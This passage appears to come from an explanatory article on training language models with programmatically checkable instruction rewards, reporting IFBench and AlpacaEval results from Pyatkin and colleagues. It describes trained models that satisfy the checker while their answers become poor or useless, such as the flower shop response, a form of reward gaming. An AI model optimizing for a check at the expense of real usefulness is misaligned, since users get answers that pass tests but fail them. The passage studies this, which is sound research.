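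Training on checkable instructions lowered ratings more generally. As Tulu's IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. The trained Qwen model had the highest IFBench score in that comparison, 53.7%, but an AlpacaEval score of only 1.1%. It had received no other training as an assistant, so a low chat rating was expected, but it is still an example of how a model can follow checkable instructions relatively well and chat very poorly.

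Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score how well responses answered each request, with the checkable instruction removed from the prompt. It scored the model higher before the training than after. Part of this difference comes from following the instructions. A summary whose words have to start with A, B, C and so on will read strangely, and a judge that hasn't seen the rule can't take it into account. But the flower shop response would be just as useless if the judge had seen all the rules.

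To reduce the damage, the researchers added a reward model to the training. A response that passed the program's check earned an extra point if the reward model scored it above 7, and otherwise lost half a point. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30%, 4.5 points above Tulu's starting score. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar instructions therefore disappeared when the reward model was added. The researchers stopped this run after 1,100 steps, though, compared with about 2,000 for their typical runs, so longer training might have recovered more of the gain.
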